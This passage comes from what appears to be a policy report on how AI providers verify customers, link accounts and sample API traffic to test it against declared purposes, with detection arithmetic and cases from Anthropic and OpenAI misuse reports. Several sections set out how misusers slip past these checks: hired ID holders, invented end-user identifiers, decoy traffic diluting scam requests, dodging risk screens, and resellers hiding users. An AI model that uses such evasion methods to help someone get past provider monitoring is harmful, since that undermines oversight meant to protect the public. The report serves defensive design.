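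Both companies refuse scans, photocopies and digital IDs, presumably because criminals can buy images of other people's passports in bulk. Requiring the physical document and a live face forces criminals to find a living person for each account, but they can still pay someone a small fee to pass the check with their own passport and hand over the password. The provider then has a verified name that doesn't belong to the person sending the requests.

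A provider may also act on information in an ID for reasons other than misuse. In October 2026, Claude users with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts immediately after verification, according to The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*. One said he was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Another appeared to be in Russia, where it does not. The Insider could not establish why Anthropic had blocked them. If nationality was the reason, Anthropic blocked a person whose location was allowed, and a business with staff from many countries would have to consider whose passport to submit.

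### End users and the safety identifier

Providers verify only the business customer, but much of the misuse may come from the customer's own users. An honest company can run a tutoring app with 50,000 students and still have one who asks the app how to culture a pathogen. If the provider can see only the app's API key, it has to either ignore the student or cut off the whole app.

OpenAI's answer is the safety identifier, its version of an end-user identifier. It works as follows.

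1. The tutoring app takes something that stays the same for each student, such as a username or email address, and hashes it. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody can calculate the text back from the string, although someone who already has a list of likely email addresses can hash them all and compare. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests using a session ID instead.
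2. The app's software puts the string in a field of every request that it makes for that student. It must do so separately for each interface it uses, because OpenAI does not carry the identifier over from, say, text to voice.
3. OpenAI's classifiers examine the requests for signs of risk. If a student's request worries them, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks.
4. If OpenAI is highly confident that the student has broken its policies, it blocks that identifier. Every later request that carries it returns an error, and the other students notice nothing.
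5. OpenAI can send the app a notice, and the app has to stop the student from simply opening a new account.

OpenAI currently applies these blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry and cannot reverse them. A biology student whom the classifier has misjudged therefore stays blocked unless the app issues a new identifier, which would look to OpenAI exactly like a banned user coming back. In cybersecurity, OpenAI instead suspends an identifier for seven days after human review and warnings, and the customer can ask for access to be restored sooner.

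OpenAI recommends safety identifiers for any product that individual people use but does not require them. In October 2022 it was stricter, and developers had to confirm before launch that their product sent them. Omitting them now puts an organisation's access at risk. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes OpenAI's threshold and the customer has sent no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to the models concerned. In biology, it returns errors and sends a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk level. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it withdraws the organisation's access. The tutoring app would take a considerable risk by leaving out identifiers, which need only about an afternoon's programming.

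Even if a customer sends identifiers, OpenAI can still cut off the organisation after repeated violations. It needs that power because the customer makes up the identifiers and OpenAI cannot check that each one belongs to a real person. The parcel gang could attach a new invented identifier to every message, and OpenAI would then be blocking users who don't exist. Invented users do leave a pattern, though. Real students come back, ask several questions in a row and send few messages at night, so an account with 30,000 identifiers that each appear only once would look odd for a tutoring app.

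Many new session IDs would look normal for a furniture shop, because most of its customers do not log in and each visit produces a new ID. A blocked shopper can therefore reload the page and carry on. A business that wants its blocks to last has to know its own users. In its best-practice guide, OpenAI advises businesses to make users register, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and to ask for a credit card or ID where the risk justifies it, but it does not enforce this advice. Requiring ID from someone asking about a sofa would be unreasonable, so the provider has to accept that some products will have anonymous users and judge those products by their traffic as a whole.

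### Matching accounts that belong together

After banning an account, a provider can use identity matching to look for others the same person controls, by comparing what accounts have in common. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued in IT Brew that companies need to profile users and detect abnormal access as well as verify accounts, because criminals can hijack a verified account's credentials.

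Accounts can be linked by a shared payment card, billing address or company registration number. They can also be linked by a shared network address or a shared device, which a website recognises from its combination of browser, screen and settings. Similar behaviour is another link. Customers usually put a fixed block of instructions at the start of each request, and if twenty accounts that look unrelated on paper send the same 800 words of instructions, with the same misspellings, the same software is probably running all of them.

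A match between two accounts proves less the more often it would occur by chance. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts. If unrelated accounts share some signal only once in every million pairs, about 500,000 unrelated pairs will still match. Requiring a second signal that coincides once in 10,000 pairs cuts that to about 50 if the two signals are independent, but often they aren't. Two colleagues may share an office network, a company card and the same model of laptop, so three matches between them prove hardly more than one.

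Linking accounts by shared details can wrongly merge separate customers. A marketing agency that pays for thirty clients' accounts with one card will look like a single actor with thirty accounts, and if one client sends spam, the provider may ban the other twenty-nine. Chains of matches make this worse. If account A shares a card with account B, and B shares a network address with C, a poorly designed program will treat A and C as the same person, although they have nothing in common.

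The opposite error is failing to link accounts that one actor controls. Someone who buys a new card for each account, rents network addresses in different cities and pays different people to show their IDs has removed most of the signals that would connect the accounts. People who copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk have a strong reason to go to this trouble. The wording and timing of the requests may still reveal the connection, but wording is getting easier to disguise because a language model can rewrite a block of instructions twenty different ways in a minute.

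A provider can compare the text of requests from different accounts only while it stores that text. *Beyond Training* gives the standard storage period for abuse monitoring as 30 days at OpenAI and 90 days at Google. Under zero data retention, no text is stored. If someone used accounts one after another, with a gap of six weeks between them, OpenAI might have only the payment and log-in records, and any summary it made at the time, to compare.

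A provider cannot reduce both errors at once without better signals, but it can apply different standards to different actions. If a weak match turns out to be wrong, reviewing the thirty accounts together wastes an hour of a reviewer's time, while banning them makes honest firms lose their product. So it makes sense to review accounts together on weak evidence but close them only on strong evidence, such as the same ID at both.

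OpenAI's limit of one verification per person is also a form of matching, but a fairly crude one, because it catches both a banned user acting alone who returns with the same passport and someone who has a personal account and a business account. Anthropic's help page sets no such limit. Forrester expects ID checks to make it easier for Anthropic to correlate users and track their activity, but Anthropic has promised to use verification data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. Linking a banned user's passport to a new account would arguably fall under the safety obligations, but routinely linking everyone's accounts would be harder to reconcile with the promise.

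End users are harder still to match. If two tutoring apps hash a student's email address in the same way, they will send OpenAI the same string, so OpenAI could in principle recognize a student at one app whom it had blocked at the other. But OpenAI also lets customers hash their own internal user numbers, which identify a user only within that customer's app. To protect students' privacy, a careful firm will mix a secret value into the hash so that outsiders cannot guess the addresses, which also prevents OpenAI from matching students across apps.

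### How the taxonomy rates account identity

*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, lists twenty ways to govern AI models once they are in use. One combines the account identity and request tracing that all four vendors in the study already offer with access to audit logs for regulators or auditors under documented procedures. Ansari gives it the top readiness rating, "currently deployable", which means that at least one major provider already runs the necessary technology commercially. The rating does not cover how complete the mechanism is or how well it withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it.

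Ansari rates each mechanism, including account identity, against four kinds of adversary at three levels of capability, with states at the highest level. The adversaries are developers, deployers (roughly what this report calls business customers), users, and people who fine-tune a model to change its behaviour.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
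| Deployer | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| User | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Developer or fine-tuner | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The last row is empty because developers and fine-tuners work on the model itself, before any request reaches the interface. A state-level deployer avoids the mechanism by running models on its own computers, where no provider sees the account. Account identity is the only one of the taxonomy's six monitoring mechanisms that Ansari rates adequate against at least one type of deployer.

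These are one researcher's judgements, based on vendors' documentation in May 2026 rather than on attempts to get past the checks. A second rater reviewed seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. The rating for low-capability users looks generous. It makes sense where the user is the account holder, but a provider can't tell which student is using a tutoring app unless the app sends identifiers, and many apps may not. On the other hand, Anthropic added its business check after Ansari collected the evidence, and that check should make it somewhat harder to use a false company, at least among the few customers it covers.

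### Cloud platforms, gateways and resellers

All of this assumes that the customer deals directly with the model's developer. A firm that uses Claude through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock signs up with the cloud company and pays it instead. The cloud company may know the firm very well after years of business, while the developer may know much less.

A cloud platform knows who its customers are and can monitor their requests. Google stores prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including some versions of Claude, regardless of the storage rules of the model's developer. But unless the platform and the developer share information, a firm banned by Anthropic could apply to a cloud platform under the same name and look like a new customer with a clean record, and neither company would know what purpose the firm had declared to the other.

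A gateway is a service that lets a developer reach many companies' models through one connection. When the gateway calls a model on its own account, the provider sees one very large customer whose traffic comes from many kinds of business. End-user identifiers can restore some of the detail. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that a developer using Vercel's gateway can attach one code per user, which the gateway puts in the field each provider uses. OpenAI and Meta receive it as a safety identifier, and Anthropic receives it as a user ID in the request's metadata. The gateway also passes the code on when there is another intermediary, such as Amazon's or Google's platform serving a Claude model, and keeps the code the same if it switches providers because the first is unavailable.

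Technical limits can prevent a provider from telling a company's users apart. On one of its interfaces, Vercel cuts user codes to 64 characters, while OpenAI accepts up to 128 for images. If a company builds its codes from a long department name followed by a staff number, the cut could remove the number, and the provider would see the whole department as one person. One employee's violation would then block everyone in the department. For embeddings, which turn text into numbers for search, Vercel passes the code on only to OpenAI's models.

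With the code, the provider can tell that two requests come from the same user, but not who the user is or which business customer's product they were using. To find out, the provider has to ask the gateway to identify the business customer, who can then identify the user. The provider can get no further than the first of them that kept no records or won't answer. A gateway could reserve part of the code for the business customer and the rest for the user. The provider could then suspend a fraudulent app without learning its name or affecting the gateway's other apps.

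A reseller that wants to hide its customers can leave the field that identifies them empty or fill it with random characters. The unofficial endpoints that *KBF* audited are unlikely to reliably pass on their users' identities, since some did not appear to serve even the model they advertised. An unapproved reseller breaks OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI has to find it before enforcing them. The reseller will look like a single customer whose requests come in many languages, at all hours and on many subjects. If one of its users does something dangerous, OpenAI can't suspend only that user and has to cut off the whole reseller, whose users will move to another one.

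## How can sampled requests be checked against the stated purpose?

Once a provider can tie requests to a known customer, it can test whether they fit the business that the customer described. It does not have to examine every request, because it can estimate what an account does from a couple of hundred conversations, much as a polling firm can estimate a country's opinions from a thousand interviews.

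Providers publish little about how they monitor their traffic. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that all of them mention automated detection but none gives details of the methods. The sampling and error rates in the worked examples below are therefore assumptions, chosen to show how the method behaves.

### The procedure

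A provider could run the check once a month, in five steps.

1. It draws a random sample of each customer's traffic, say 200 conversations, spread over the whole month.
2. A classifier, usually another language model with a list of categories, labels each conversation by topic and by risk. It can also note the language, the tools involved and whether a user asked a question.
3. A program counts the labels and compares the totals with the purpose record, for example with the languages and excluded uses that the furniture shop declared.
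4. If an account stands out, a person reads some of its sampled conversations next to the record and the account's history.
5. If the reviewer finds no innocent explanation, the provider asks the customer about it, and then warns, limits or suspends the account if the answer doesn't settle the matter.

Sampling a fixed number of conversations per customer works better than sampling a fixed percentage. The precision of an estimate depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the account size, so a sample of 200 conversations is about as informative for a customer with ten million requests as for one with ten thousand. A 1% sample would include only 100 requests from the smaller customer, perhaps 17 conversations, which is too few to judge, and 100,000 requests from the larger one, far more than the provider needs.

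Sampling whole conversations also works better than sampling single requests, because it is often the combination of requests that reveals a plan. *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable* points out that buying duct tape is normal and so is buying zip ties. If a provider samples one request in a hundred independently, its chance of drawing both requests in a particular pair is one in 10,000. With end-user identifiers, it could also sample everything that one user did in a day.

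The reviewer should read the answers as well as the requests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* recommends that providers look for answers that contain both refusal language and the operational detail the user wanted. A program that counts refusals would record such an answer as a successful refusal.

### Signals that need no reading

Some mismatches show up in a provider's billing records. Javadi and colleagues, who proposed this kind of monitoring in 2020, listed warning signs for image and face-recognition services. Some of these signs can be detected from only the time and size of each request, while others require the provider to examine the images or the model's output.

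| Warning sign | What it may point to | What the provider has to examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High rate of face-detection requests | Surveillance of a population | Request times only |
| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of a population | The number of faces in the answer |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | Match counts, or the faces themselves |
| Many attempts to identify the same person | A threat to that person's privacy | Records of inputs and matches |
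| Objects on a blacklist, such as placards | A controversial use, such as screening protests | The labels in the answer |
| Sharp change from the customer's own past use | Misuse that nobody foresaw | Request counts and services used |
| Use unlike that of other customers | Misuse that nobody foresaw | The same, across all customers |
| Probing that could reconstruct the model or its training data | Theft of the model or of personal data | Query patterns, perhaps across several accounts |

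Only the request rate and the two comparisons of usage work on billing records alone. They also carry over most easily to language models, because they do not depend on what the service does. In a follow-up paper, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, Javadi, Norval and colleagues used clustering software to group customers by usage pattern and showed that this can separate common behaviour from outliers. On its own, though, clustering shows only that a customer is unusual.

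Billing records for language models are more detailed than those for image services. According to *Beyond Training*, all four vendors in its study count the tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter text) in each request, and they separate new text from stored text reused from an earlier request. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied two years of traffic at OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, without seeing any text. For each request, they had the time, the model, the region, the number of tokens in and out, whether the user cancelled the answer and whether the request involved tools.

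Records like these would probably be enough to expose the parcel gang. A customer-service program normally resends the conversation so far with each new question, so its requests get longer over the course of a chat. The gang's requests would all be about the same length, and none would follow from another. The provider would also see that the traffic ran evenly through the night.

The topic of a request is harder to infer without its text. *Beyond Training* describes a possible substitute for the text that applies to models made up of many specialised parts, called experts. Each request activates only a few experts, so a log of the active ones could show whether an account mostly generates code or mostly looks up facts. None of the vendors in the study offers such logs to customers, but according to the paper the technique should be feasible within two or three years. Even without the text,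 the logs would reveal something about the content of requests.

Honest customers change their behaviour too, sometimes suddenly. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which draws on a daily sample, found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. By 16 April they had dropped sharply. If a provider compared a tax-advice app only with the app's own past, it would raise an alarm every spring. Comparing it with other tax apps would show that use of all of them had surged together. A purpose record could also include the tax season in advance, as the furniture shop's includes its January sale.

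### The chance of catching a bad request

Suppose a customer sends a million requests in a month and 100 of them break the provider's rules. The provider examines a random share *s* of all requests, and its classifier recognises a violation with probability *d*, called its sensitivity. If *s* is 1% and *d* is 80%, how likely is the provider to catch at least one violation?

The provider catches a given violation only if the request is in the sample and the classifier recognises it. The probability of both is *s* × *d*, or 0.8%. It misses that violation with probability 1 − *sd*. If the violations are independent of each other, it misses all *m* of them with probability (1 − *sd*)^*m*. So the chance of catching at least one is

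1 − (1 − *sd*)^*m*

With the numbers above, a provider that reads 1% of the traffic has a chance of 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%, of noticing a customer who broke the rules 100 times. The chance reaches 95% after about 370 violations.

The assumption of independence matters most when the provider samples heavily. A fraudster who uses one template produces 100 nearly identical messages, and a classifier that misses one of them may miss them all. In the extreme case, it recognises either every copy or none. The chance of detection at 1% sampling then falls only from 55% to 51%. At 100% sampling, the formula gives near certainty but the true chance is 80%, because reading more messages doesn't help if the classifier can't recognise the template.

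False alarms are the larger problem. Assume the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean requests, which would be a good result. The sample of 10,000 requests contains one violation on average, so the classifier flags about 100 clean requests and an average of 0.8 violations. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing this one customer takes more than eight hours, with a 55% chance of seeing a real violation.

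Increasing the sample does not help with this. The expected number of clean requests flagged is *s* times the false-alarm rate *f* times the number of clean requests. The expected number of violations flagged is *s* × *d* × *m*. Dividing one by the other cancels *s*:

clean flags ÷ true flags = *f* × (clean requests) ÷ (*d* × *m*)

The classifier produces 0.01 × 999,900 ÷ 80, or about 125, false alarms for each violation it finds, whatever the sampling rate. If the provider samples 10% of the traffic, it finds eight violations and gets 1,000 false alarms. The ratio improves only if the classifier makes fewer mistakes or the provider samples traffic where violations are more common. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the ratio to about 12.

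### Testing the account as a whole

The arithmetic looks much better if the provider checks whether the account as a whole fits its stated purpose. Individual flags can then be wrong, because the provider judges their total.

Suppose about 2% of conversations with legitimate customer-service bots are on other subjects, such as shoppers asking for poems. In a sample of 200 conversations, the provider would expect four of these. The number varies by chance, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, is the square root of 200 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about two. Ten off-purpose conversations would therefore be about three standard deviations above the expected number.

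When counts are small, the exact chance that an honest customer has a count three or more standard deviations above the mean is about 75 in 10,000. A bell curve would give about 13 in 10,000, but small counts do not follow one, because they cannot go below zero and have a longer tail at the top. A provider that tested 10,000 honest customers every month would therefore see about 75 of them at or above that line each month, and about 860 would reach it at least once in a year.

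This is still far better than flagging single requests. Suppose that, alongside the honest customers, 50 accounts use the model for something else in 10% of their conversations. The test catches practically all 50, so about two in five flagged accounts deserve attention, compared with one in 126 flagged requests in the earlier example. If the provider raises the threshold from ten conversations to 13, it flags only about two honest customers a month and still catches 97% of the accounts with a 10% mismatch. Because a small change in the threshold makes a large difference, a provider should calculate it exactly instead of relying on a rule of thumb about standard deviations.

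One weakness of the test is that honest customers do not all have the same 2% rate. A chatbot on a student website will attract more homework questions than one for a plumbing wholesaler, so a provider that uses one figure for both will flag the student website every month. The provider needs separate baselines for different kinds of business, measured on accounts that its staff have already checked.

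A customer can also hide misuse among ordinary requests. If the parcel gang kept its scam messages to 3% of its traffic, the test with a threshold of ten would flag it in only about 8% of months. To do that, the gang would have to send about 32 harmless conversations for every scam message, which a cheap model could write. The cost might not deter it, but 1,000 scam messages a day would need 32,000 decoys, and an account that has declared 400 conversations a day cannot send that many without exceeding its stated volume. The sampled check and the declared quota are therefore more useful together than either would be alone.

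### How accurately software labels real traffic

These checks depend on a classifier that can recognise when a request doesn't match the stated purpose. In the closest published test, *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) tried to stop chatbots from answering questions outside their subject, for example to keep a healthcare-policy bot from writing computer code. They used GPT-4o to generate pairs of system prompts (the developer's fixed instructions to the model) and user messages, half of them off-topic, and trained two small classifiers to tell which messages were off-topic.

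On 17,201 new pairs, the better classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of its flags were correct. A cruder method that measures how similar the two texts are caught only 42%. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, did almost as well as the trained classifiers without any training for the task, though more of its flags were wrong. One of the trained classifiers handled 2,216 pairs a minute on a single Nvidia T4, a modest graphics chip, so it could check a million requests in about seven and a half hours.

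The results were weaker on messages that GPT-4o had not written. On JailbreakBench, an outside collection that mixes harmless requests with attempts to get forbidden content, the same classifier found 68% of the harmful messages, and 76% of its flags were correct. The other classifier found 82% of the harmful messages. Chua and colleagues also warn that their experiments were mostly in English, and that "off-topic" means little if the system prompt allows the chatbot to discuss anything. The same would be true of a stated purpose as broad as the marketing agency's "AI-powered customer engagement".

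The 99% figure also comes from a test in which half the messages were off-topic. In an account where only 2% are, one in three of the same classifier's flags would be wrong. A provider would also have to compare messages with the purpose record instead of the system prompt. The customer writes the system prompt, so matching messages against it only shows whether users are straying from the product. The parcel gang's system prompt would ask for redelivery notices, so every message would be on topic.

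Labelling business traffic by use is already routine, at least for research. In September 2025, Anthropic published its first analysis of a large fraction of its direct API requests, sorted by business task. It found that coding dominated both API and consumer app use, and that companies used the API for coding and office work more than consumers used the app for them. The January edition, Anthropic (2026), found more than 3,000 work tasks in the consumer app, with the ten most common making up 24% of the sampled conversations. By June, Anthropic was also sorting conversations into more than 30 kinds of output, such as reports, emails and recipes. These economic studies report totals, but the third step of the procedure needs the same labels kept for each customer.

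OpenRouter labels a smaller share of its traffic, running the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts through a Google service that assigns subject categories. The sampled customers opted in for a discount, and OpenRouter does not link the labels to them. A provider checking stated purposes would have to change most of this. An opt-in sample would leave out anyone with something to hide, and a long system prompt might use up the 1,000 characters before the user's question. At 0.25%, the furniture shop's 2,400 requests a day would yield six, so the provider would need more than a month to collect 200.

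*Clio* (2024) gives the most detail on accuracy and cost. Clio is Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations without having staff read them. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then titles the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy. Anthropic tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects it knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right top-level category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

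At that price, a provider could label 200 conversations from each of 10,000 customers for just under $1,000 a month. Human review would cost much more. If a reviewer took an hour to look into each of the 75 honest customers that exceed the threshold by chance, the provider would pay for 75 hours of work on false alarms alone. Better classifiers and thresholds would therefore save more money than cheaper models.

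A classifier that mislabels 6% of on-purpose conversations and 6% of off-purpose ones is good enough for the account test if the provider allows for the errors. With that classifier, an honest account with four off-purpose conversations in 200 would appear to have about 16. If the provider still expected four, it would flag nearly all its customers. If it measured the baseline with the same classifier, it would expect 16, and an account with a 10% mismatch would stand out clearly at about 30. An account with a 5% mismatch would show about 21, which would usually be too close to the baseline to detect.

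Software and people agree less often when the categories are finer. In *How are AI agents used* (2026), a language model sorted 177,000 tools that AI agents can call, and graduates in machine learning sorted a random 100 of them without seeing the model's choices. They agreed with the model in 74% of cases on the occupational task and in 81% on whether a tool only gathers information or acts on the outside world. The second distinction is often more important for a purpose check. A support bot that looks up orders has a different risk from one that can send text messages, and a provider can see that difference without knowing which profession a tool belongs to.

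Classifiers for harmful content make errors, and Anthropic used Clio to look for them. It had a model score a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the flags from its safety classifiers. The scores and flags correlated at 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They also wrongly flagged programming questions that bordered on security and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content.

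False alarms affect some businesses much more than others. An average false-alarm rate of 1% could mean almost no false alarms for a furniture shop and a great many for a recruitment agency that uses the model to improve CVs, so the agency would wrongly appear to break its stated purpose again and again. A provider should therefore use its record of stated purposes to measure false alarms separately for each purpose.

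### Random samples, weighted samples and full screening

A provider can find more violations in a sample of the same size by drawing more heavily from traffic that looks risky. Suppose a simple screen, based on billing records and keywords, flags 5% of the million requests, and 60 of the 100 violations are among them. The provider draws 8,000 requests from the flagged group and 2,000 from the rest. The table compares this with random sampling and with running the classifier on every request. All three methods use the same classifier.

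| Method | Requests classified | Violations flagged | Clean requests flagged | Chance of catching a single, lone violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 1% | 10,000 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Risk-weighted | 10,000 | 7.7 | 100 | about 8% |
| Random, 10% | 100,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 80 | 10,000 | 80% |

The risk-weighted sample finds as many violations as a random sample ten times its size, with a tenth of the false alarms. These gains depend on how well the initial screen identifies suspicious requests. A criminal who learns what the screen looks for can keep requests out of the suspicious group, where the provider reads 16% of them, and in the remaining group, where it reads 0.2%. The provider should therefore keep some of the sample random.

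A sample weighted toward strange requests is also unsuitable for testing whether the account fits its stated purpose. Because the provider selected for strange requests, finding ten among 200 is weak evidence about the account. The provider can correct for this by weighting each request in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, but then a few requests that were unlikely to be selected determine most of the estimate, which makes it unreliable. Keeping a separate random sample of 200 conversations for this test is simpler.

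The last column of the table shows why neither kind of sampling can protect against a rare catastrophe. A customer that uses a support account for marketing has to send thousands of messages to make money, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice. Someone who wants help with a step in making a pathogen may need only one answer. With a 1% sample, the provider has a 0.8% chance of catching that request, and probably only after the model has answered. *Clio* describes the same limit in Anthropic's tool, which finds patterns across many conversations and is "not useful" for spotting a single case of extreme misuse.

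For those few subjects, the provider has to screen every request before the answer goes out. OpenAI does this when it holds back an answer to run further checks. The extra computing is manageable. Shah and colleagues mention classifiers that reuse the numbers the model already computes while producing an answer. False alarms are a bigger problem. In the example, full screening flags 10,000 clean requests, which would take one reviewer 21 weeks to check at five minutes each.

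Providers can reduce the share of false alarms by screening in stages. If a second, slower classifier re-examines everything the first one flagged and clears nine in ten of the clean requests, 1,000 false alarms remain. If it also wrongly clears a fifth of the real violations the first one caught, 64 of the original 100 are still flagged. The ratio of false alarms to real violations falls from 125 to one to about 16 to one. It would fall much further if the two classifiers made unrelated mistakes, but models with similar training tend to make the same ones.

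Screening every request for danger is also a poor substitute for the purpose check. If a debt collector registered as a charity, each of its requests could be polite and lawful, and a classifier that looks for danger would pass them all. The provider would discover the lie only by comparing the account's requests with its stated purpose. A sample of 200 is enough for that, and reading the other million requests would cost much more and expose many more private conversations without making the answer much clearer.

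### Asking, warning, limiting and suspending

The cheapest response to an account that crosses the threshold is to draw another sample, since labelling another 200 conversations costs about ten cents at Clio's price. Of the 75 honest customers who crossed it by chance, fewer than one would be expected to cross it again, while an account with a 10% mismatch would do so more than 99% of the time. Customers who cross it twice do differ from the baseline, although many will have a good reason.

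The natural next step is therefore to ask the customer. The furniture shop's provider might write that it has noticed job applications in the support account and ask whether the shop has added a new use. The shop can reply in a minute and correct its record. Asking takes the provider little effort even when the suspicion is wrong. This matters because a statistical test alone can't distinguish a fraud from a firm that has launched a product. But a question also warns customers who are misusing the model, so if the sampled conversations show a fraud in progress, the provider should act without asking first.

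If the customer does not answer or gives an explanation that the traffic contradicts, the provider sends a warning with a deadline and then imposes limits. It can cap volume at the declared level, switch off a tool that the record does not mention, or block a single end user. These measures hurt an honest customer less than suspension would and stop much of the damage from a dishonest one. For example, a customer who declared a support bot does not need to send text messages, so the provider can remove that ability while the discussion continues. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest restricting access for users who often set off safety monitors.

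OpenAI's published sequence of errors, warnings and suspensions responds to dangerous requests and has no comparable step for asking about purpose. In cybersecurity, OpenAI may limit a customer's access while it reviews the activity, and it says its systems are still being calibrated and may occasionally flag legitimate security research. A penetration-testing firm could therefore lose a few days' work because an automated system misclassified what it does.

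Acting before the review is finished is easier to defend for a suspected cyberattack than for a purpose mismatch. An hour's delay could let an attacker into a network, but a shop writing product descriptions on the wrong account does no harm while someone reads a few of them. Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's groups alone. A small number of authorised staff first read the conversations behind a suspicious group. They can trace the results to individual accounts because Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections for this work. Anthropic also runs Clio on part of its direct API traffic for safety investigations.

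That traffic does not include trusted organisations under zero data retention. If a provider stores none of a customer's requests, it cannot sample them at the end of the month or have a reviewer read them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compensates by blocking suspicious requests individually, sometimes halfway through an answer. For purpose checks, a provider could label a sample of requests as they pass through and keep only the counts, much as OpenRouter's classifier works in memory without storing the text. The provider could then see, for example, that 30 of 200 conversations did not fit the declared purpose, but nobody could check whether the classifier was right, so the provider could hardly do more than ask the customer.

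## Have these checks caught misuse of AI models?

Providers have caught a good deal of misuse by examining requests and linking accounts to one another. No provider in the cases below says it noticed that a customer's requests didn't match the customer's stated purpose. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on accounts they have banned, and each company chooses which cases to publish.

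Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks that misused its models (OpenAI, 2025). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had found and Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts banned in that year, because the study needed cases with enough detail to classify. The share that posed a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise. To calculate a success rate from either company's count, an outsider would also need to know how many offenders the company missed and how many honest customers it banned.

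### How the published cases began

The fullest source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven areas of harm from December 2025 to August 2026. In three of those areas, the individual cases can be sorted by how Anthropic says it found them.

| Area | Cases | Tip from outside | Anthropic's own detection or investigation | Origin not explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
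| Influence operations | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Biology | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

"Own detection or investigation" could mean a classifier, a shared payment card or an analyst's hunch, and Anthropic names the first signal in only one of those 12 cases. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic investigated because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

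OpenAI's published evidence also relies heavily on the content users submitted. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Members of one group uploaded a report on their own objectives and their strategy for evading detection on social media. A member of the other called the group's social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. These details explain how OpenAI worked out what the users were doing, but not what first drew its attention to them. Because the users had ChatGPT accounts, these cases provide little evidence about checks on firms that build products with AI models.

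Identity links mattered most when somebody already knew about the offender. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A tip from OpenAI about an offender who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to an account producing batches of 50 political tweets in Kenya. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp about scammers in Cambodia. In one of the biology cases, Anthropic traced an account's logins to network addresses that a banned group of accounts had also used. Good identity records help a provider use such leads once someone has noticed the offender.

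Anthropic also searched by institution, which is closer to what a KYC check would do. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could have served military purposes. Knowing who the customers were narrowed the search, but Anthropic still had to read the work to tell which projects were worrying.

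### Whether a stated purpose ever mattered

People in these cases lied about their purposes, though mostly to Claude or to third parties. Someone in China posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector while using Claude to write a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon. A platform for manipulating Malaysian elections was presented as a tool against disinformation. Anthropic doesn't report checking either claim against anything the user declared when opening the account. According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page on how its investigators work, their cases come from detection tools, the enforcement team, partners and open sources.

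A record of the account's declared purpose might have helped in the Kenya case. The operator used the same template for tweets praising a minister and posts promoting retail brands. If the account had declared retail marketing and excluded politics, reviewing a sample of its requests would have revealed the mismatch.

Comparing a customer's declared use with its actual requests would probably not have exposed a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised them as fully human, but over two weeks in April 2026 Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app. If it had declared "role-play and companionship", its requests would have matched that description, because the deception was in the advertising. A provider would have had to look at the apps themselves,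 as OpenAI once did with GPT-3 products. Even that might have failed, since the studio hid some features while app stores were reviewing its products.

### The distillation campaigns

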